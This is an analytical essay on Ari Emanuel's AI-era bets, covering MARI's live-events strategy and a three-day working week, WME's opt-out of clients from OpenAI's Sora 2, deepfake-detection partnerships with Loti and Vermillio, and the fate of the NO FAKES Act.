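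Musk announced that he would appeal and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". He had a point. The verdict form, reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026), shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and never reached the accusations. But the time limit depended on when Musk knew, or should have known, about the conduct he was suing over, so the verdict makes it harder to argue that Altman kept him uninformed.

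The trial did not establish whether the bid was genuine. Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, testified about it, but Swift (2026) reported that the judge decided to strike that testimony because Birchall had no personal knowledge of the bid.

### MARI and the three-day week

MARI began in 2025 with about $2 billion in funding. Its early holdings included the Frieze art fairs and the Miami Open and Madrid Open tennis tournaments, all of which Endeavor had owned while Emanuel ran it. On the All-In Podcast, he presented his live businesses, including the UFC and WWE, as a bet on human contact while others were investing heavily in data centres.

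Emanuel reasons that AI makes recorded entertainment such as films and programmes cheap to produce, so there will soon be far more of it than anyone can watch. He also expects AI to take over much of people's work and shorten the working week to three days, leaving them four days to fill. They will want to spend some of that time in company. A live event such as a tennis final happens once, in one place, with a limited number of seats, so its owner can charge more as demand rises.

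The claim about scarcity is the strongest part of the argument. Tennis's governing bodies limit the number of top tournaments, so a rival cannot create another Miami Open, however much AI it has. Broadcasters already pay heavily for live sport. In August 2025 Paramount agreed to pay TKO $7.7 billion over seven years for the American rights to the UFC, roughly double ESPN's annual rate. The argument is weaker for events that anyone can copy, such as a food festival, because high prices would attract competitors. Emanuel's wish to stage a fight between Musk's robots also suggests that even he does not think a live audience always needs human performers.

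He has much less evidence for the three-day week. He points to Thursday hotel bookings, changes in when people drive and the four-day week in the Netherlands. The first two probably reflect working from home, which became common during the pandemic. Someone who checks into a hotel on Thursday may well work there on Friday, so the bookings help a company that sells long weekends but don't show that people are working less.

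The Dutch work less, about 32 hours a week on average against 36 in the European Union as a whole. They have done so for decades, mainly because so many of them, especially women, work part-time. Part-time work spread there from the 1980s onwards and had nothing to do with AI. The Dutch example shows that a rich country can manage with short hours, but not that technology causes them.

A British trial in 2022 would have been better evidence for Emanuel. The 61 organisations involved gave their staff a shorter week, typically four days, on full pay, and 56 decided to continue after the trial. They had volunteered, so they were probably the kind of employer for which a shorter week works best, and a four-day week is a smaller change than a three-day week.

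History is less encouraging. Unions and federal law helped cut American factory workers' hours from around 60 a week in the late nineteenth century to about 40 by the 1940s. Output per hour has more than quadrupled since then, yet full-time employees still work about 40 hours. John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that his grandchildren's generation would work 15 hours a week, and he was roughly right about how much richer they would be. But people mostly took the gains as higher income, or employers kept them. AI could be different if it replaces labour far more completely than earlier machines did, but then it is not obvious why employers would keep everyone on.

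### Who would buy the tickets

Suppose a firm employs 100 people for five days a week, and AI cuts the weekly work from 500 days to 300. The firm can keep all 100 people for three days each, or keep 60 for five days and dismiss the other 40. Emanuel's forecast of full employment assumes the first choice. Many employers would prefer the second, because each extra employee costs money to train and manage and, in the United States, often to insure.

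Even if everyone kept their job, Emanuel's customers would need money as well as shorter hours. At the same hourly rate, a three-day week pays 60% of a five-day wage. Hourly pay would have to rise by two-thirds to keep weekly income the same, and the firm would then save nothing on wages by using AI. Workers might get such a rise if they were much more productive and had bargaining power, or governments might tax the owners of AI and give people the money. Emanuel's forecast depends on something like this happening, because otherwise the people with the most free time would be the least able to afford tickets to a tennis tournament.

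In a real "post-work utopia", New York magazine's phrase for his bet, all of people's spending money would have to come from something other than wages. The forecast of full employment is also hard to reconcile with Musk's claim that each robot would replace five workers, which Emanuel repeated in the same interview. Both could be true if people found enough new kinds of work, but he did not say what those would be.

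Emanuel's admission that he does not know enough about AI counts more against his prediction of what it will do to other people's jobs than against his call for rules.

MARI could make money even if Emanuel is wrong that AI will bring a three-day week, so its profits would be poor evidence that he was right. Art fairs depend on wealthy collectors, and the best seats at a tennis tournament go to companies and the well-off. If AI made the owners of capital much richer and left many other people without work, demand for these events might rise faster than it would under a three-day week for everyone. Emanuel was also buying live events long before he had a theory about AI, starting with the bull-riding circuit and the UFC.

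## How WME deals with AI companies over performers' faces and voices

In autumn 2025, WME told OpenAI to keep the agency's clients out of the video app Sora 2. WME had already partnered with two start-ups that search for imitations of its clients, and one of the start-ups also helps performers license digital replicas of themselves. Chris Jacquemin, who runs WME's digital strategy, has spoken for the agency on these matters, while Emanuel has mostly talked about AI in general.

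### What the tools can do with a performer

An AI video model learns from a huge number of videos what people and places look like and how they move, then produces clips from descriptions that users type. If the training videos included a lot of footage of one famous actor, the model may be able to reproduce that actor's face from a name or a role. Some tools also let users supply a photograph, or a short recording of the voice they want to copy. Developers try to block unwanted imitations with filters that reject certain names or check the finished clip. But the model may still have learned the face, so a request that gets past the filters can produce an imitation.

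Control over these copies can be worth more to a performer than the fee for any one of them, because advertisers pay extra for exclusivity. A watch company that hires an actor doesn't want the actor's face in a rival's ads a month later, and an actor who can't stop imitations can't credibly promise exclusivity. If the deal falls through, the agency also loses its commission.

Hollywood's actors went on strike in 2023 partly over digital replicas. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio needs an actor's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the intended use, before it uses a replica. If the replica does work the actor would otherwise have done on the same production, the studio generally pays the actor for the days of work saved. Some performers remained dissatisfied, according to a New York Times report carried by the Deccan Herald. The contract binds only the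 producers that signed it, not a technology company with a video app.

### Sora 2 and WME's notice

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app for sharing the videos it generates. A feature called "cameos" let people record a short video of themselves, with sound, and then appear in generated scenes. OpenAI had told agencies and studios beforehand that copyrighted characters could appear unless their owners opted out, but that recognisable public figures would appear only if they opted in, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Music Business Worldwide's *OpenAI’s Sora promises ‘unprecedented realism’ in AI-generated videos*.

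WME notified OpenAI that it was opting out all its clients. Jacquemin told WME's agents about the notice in a memo, saying artists should have a choice in how they appear and how others use their likeness. The press quoted the memo rather than the notice, so it is unclear who signed the notice or exactly what it demanded. WME may have asked OpenAI only to block the clients' faces, or also to stop training on their work.

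WME seemed to be refusing something that OpenAI had already promised not to do. But No Film School's *Hollywood Fights Back Against Sora 2* reported that Jacquemin said the opt-out applied whether or not the owners of films and shows had opted out the works his clients appear in. A studio usually owns a character, while the actor has rights in the face. If a studio left a character in Sora, users might generate that character with the actor's face, and OpenAI could answer that the owner hadn't objected. This was a real risk, because early users got material from the film *Dune* as well as from cartoons such as *South Park*.

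OpenAI's safeguards for real people also failed, so WME had good reason not to rely on the company's promise alone. Users made clips with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not opted in. He complained to the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October the union, Cranston, OpenAI and two of WME's rivals, CAA and United Talent Agency (UTA), issued a joint statement. OpenAI expressed regret and said it had strengthened its controls. Sean Astin, the union's president, welcomed the opt-in policy but said performers also needed a federal law.

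Fortune (2025) reported that CAA and UTA opted out their clients about a week after WME did. UTA called the app "exploitation, not innovation". CAA said that control, permission and payment were fundamental rights, according to eWeek's *Hollywood Agencies and Studios Push Back on Sora 2*. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, demanded on 6 October that OpenAI act against copyright infringement.

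Altman had already begun to give way on characters. In a post within a week of the launch, he promised their owners controls closer to opt-in, including the power to keep a character out. He also said OpenAI would try sharing revenue with owners who let users generate their characters, and warned that some clips would still get through. WME's notice came before the post and may have influenced him. But the change concerned characters, most of which belong to studios, and Music Business Worldwide attributed it to complaints from rights holders in general.

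In December 2025 Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The licence excluded actors' faces and voices. WME had asked for that separation, but Disney may have excluded them only because it had no right to license them.

The arrangement did not last, because OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora (AP, 2026). It ended the app and website on 26 April and said the service that let other companies build on Sora would close on 24 September, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. VentureBeat, citing The Hollywood Reporter, reported that the Disney deal was off too. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the closure to Sora's heavy use of scarce computing power and OpenAI's wish to concentrate on products for businesses. Given those reasons, WME can't fairly count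 the closure as a victory.

A notice to one company also does not bind others. Someone used Seedance 2.0, a video model from the Chinese company ByteDance, to make a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt that spread online in February 2026. Around the start of that year, users of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, turned large numbers of ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images before xAI restricted the tool. Jacquemin's principle that people should choose how they appear applies to xAI at least as clearly as to OpenAI. Because Emanuel is Musk's friend, WME's treatment of xAI is a good test of whether the agency applies the principle evenly.

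### Finding copies and selling licences

WME uses outside companies' technology instead of building its own. It began working with the AI company Loti in late 2023 and announced a partnership with another, Vermillio, in January 2024. CAA chose to create and store its own digital copies of clients' faces and voices, according to Vermillio's *Two Groundbreaking Approaches To Implementing AI Into The Film Industry*, a summary of an article in TheWrap. Vermillio presents WME's approach as quicker and cheaper, but it has a commercial interest in saying so. The drawback is that clients have to trust an outside company with recordings an imitator could use.

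Loti's work is purely defensive. Clients supply a few photographs from different angles and some short audio clips. Loti's software searches the web for matches, reports them and sends removal requests to the platforms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood celebs are scared of deepfakes* (2024). WME's staff previously dealt with deepfakes case by case. Loti's chief executive, Luke Arrigoni, would not tell the newspaper what the deal cost or how many WME clients used the service.

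Arrigoni said in TheWrap's *Inside the AI Ground War Against Celebrity Deepfakes* that Loti may send as many as 1,000 removal requests in a day for one prominent client. Platforms usually take down explicit material quickly. Accounts that impersonate a celebrity are more common and harder to deal with, and they can do a lot of financial damage. Some clients leave harmless fan videos alone.

Vermillio's product, TraceID, looks for unauthorised uses of a client's face, voice or work. WME's clients also get an online dashboard where they can license their data to other companies or build their own AI tools, according to Vermillio's announcement. Jacquemin said in the announcement that TraceID would protect clients and also "create new revenue streams".

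According to The Ankler's *AI is Stealing Your Client’s Name, Image & Likeness. You Can Win*, Vermillio shows a star how much AI companies might pay. The star decides whether to license, and Vermillio then checks that the buyer stays within the agreed uses. The star therefore consents before the sale, whereas characters appeared in Sora 2 without prior consent. Vermillio has a commercial reason to make the threat and the market look large, so its estimates need checking against what buyers actually pay.

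Most of the financial terms are private. WME's clients get what the announcement calls a preferred rate, which suggests that they, or someone on their behalf, pay Vermillio. In 2025 Vermillio offered the public a free version and plans at $10 and $99 a month, and charged companies $4,000 a month. In the announcement, neither firm disclosed how the client, Vermillio and WME divide the income from a licence, or whether Vermillio pays WME for bringing in customers. Performers would want to know both before deciding whether to follow the agency's advice.

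Some performers have announced their own licences. In November 2025 Matthew McConaughey let the voice company ElevenLabs produce a Spanish version of his newsletter in his voice, and Michael Caine made his voice available through the company's marketplace. These deals show that there are buyers, but not how much a less famous actor could earn.

Jacquemin was openly interested in the opportunity well before Sora 2. In spring 2025, Low interviewed him for *WME's Top Digital Exec* about AI giving creators "superpowers" and large paydays. Hundreds of writers, actors and film-makers had just signed a letter to President Trump, after OpenAI and Google proposed that AI companies should be able to train on copyrighted work. WME has to represent clients who would like to license a replica of themselves as well as those who would never agree to one.

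### AI inside WME and TKO

Emanuel has said little about how his own companies use AI. In September 2025 he told the All-In Podcast that TKO and WME were setting up "a whole program" to see how AI could help them. He added that studios and clients were working separately on using AI in production. He gave no details of the programme's work or cost, and did not say whether it would replace any staff.

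More is public about AI deals in TKO's sports. In November 2024 the UFC announced a partnership with IBM to build an AI system that draws statistics and storylines about fighters from the UFC's data, for use in broadcasts and online. In April 2025 the UFC signed a multi-year partnership with Meta that covers Meta's AI and smart glasses. Dana White, who runs the UFC, had joined Meta's board that January. So Emanuel's companies are customers and partners of AI developers, and they also criticize one of them.

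### State law and the NO FAKES Act

An agency can refuse permission only if the law gives its client rights over their likeness. In the United States, these rights currently come from state law, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery explained, so they vary by state. California lets people sue anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice or likeness in advertising or on goods without consent. This works well against a fake advertisement but less well against a fan who invents a film scene and posts it for fun, because the fan isn't obviously selling anything. Tennessee went further in 2024 with the ELVIS Act, which explicitly protects voices and covers tools made mainly for unauthorised copying.

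The rules for the dead also vary. Sora 2 users made so many offensive clips of Martin Luther King Jr. that OpenAI, at his estate's request, stopped them from generating videos of him. His daughter Bernice King pointed out that many states let heirs control a dead person's likeness, some for up to 100 years, Fortune reported.

Removing a copy of a performer's face or voice from the internet can be harder than proving that it is unlawful. Copyright law has a quick procedure, which Vermillio uses, in which the owner sends a notice and the platform takes the material down to avoid liability. This works for a deepfake that reuses a copyrighted photograph or film clip, but it works poorly if a model has generated every frame, because nobody can copyright a face. Federal law requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours of a valid request, but that requirement does not cover a fake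 advertisement or an invented film scene.

The proposed NO FAKES Act would fill much of this gap. It would give every individual, famous or not, a federal intellectual property right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, as Donaldson (2026) explained for the law firm Holland & Knight. The 1996 law that protects platforms from most claims over users' posts makes an exception for intellectual property. Courts disagree about whether state likeness rights fall within that exception, and classifying the new right as federal intellectual property would settle the question.

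The bill would require platforms to remove unlicensed replicas and would prohibit distributing them or offering a product designed primarily to create them, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Sora 2 would probably have escaped the ban on products because it had many other uses. OpenAI would still have had to deal with unlicensed replicas in the app, since the company made the clips and ran the service that showed them.

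The bill would set penalties of up to $750,000 and limit a licence for a replica to ten years, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. The ten-year limit would stop a young actor from signing away the rights to their face for life, and would bring the actor and their agent back to negotiate every decade.

The American Civil Liberties Union and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, oppose the bill because they expect platforms to remove too much. A platform that receives a complaint often can't tell whether a video is a fraud or a lawful parody. It risks a large penalty if it wrongly leaves the video up, but almost nothing if it takes down a lawful parody. Anyone who dislikes a video could therefore get it removed by complaining, which critics call a "heckler's veto". Some senators who let the bill through committee shared the concern.

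The 2025 version exempted news, documentaries, satire and parody, and penalised people who knowingly sent false notices. Those provisions would help a comedian who ended up in court more than one whose video was removed during the week people wanted to watch it. The objection is good, but it applies mainly to the removal system. Congress could keep the right to sue the maker of a replica and require stronger evidence before a platform has to take something down.

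WME supports the idea, and the bill's sponsors named it as an endorser of the 2024 version, along with CAA, Vermillio and OpenAI. Even with Sora 2, OpenAI's stated policy for living people was opt-in, which fits with its support for the bill. A large company can also follow one federal rule more easily than many state ones. At Aspen, Emanuel spoke about AI in general and did not mention likeness rights in the answer that the press reported.

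Members of Congress introduced the current version of the NO FAKES Act on 20 May 2026. It was the fourth version in about three years, and new backers in media and technology gave it perhaps its best chance so far, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by a unanimous voice vote on 18 June. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Cruz single-handedly blocked it on 30 September, reopening a long quarrel over AI regulation with the bill's co-sponsor Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican.

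In a New York Times essay on 21 November, CAA's chief executive, Bryan Lourd, was still urging Congress to pass the bill (Galindo, 2026, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*). If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it a fifth time.
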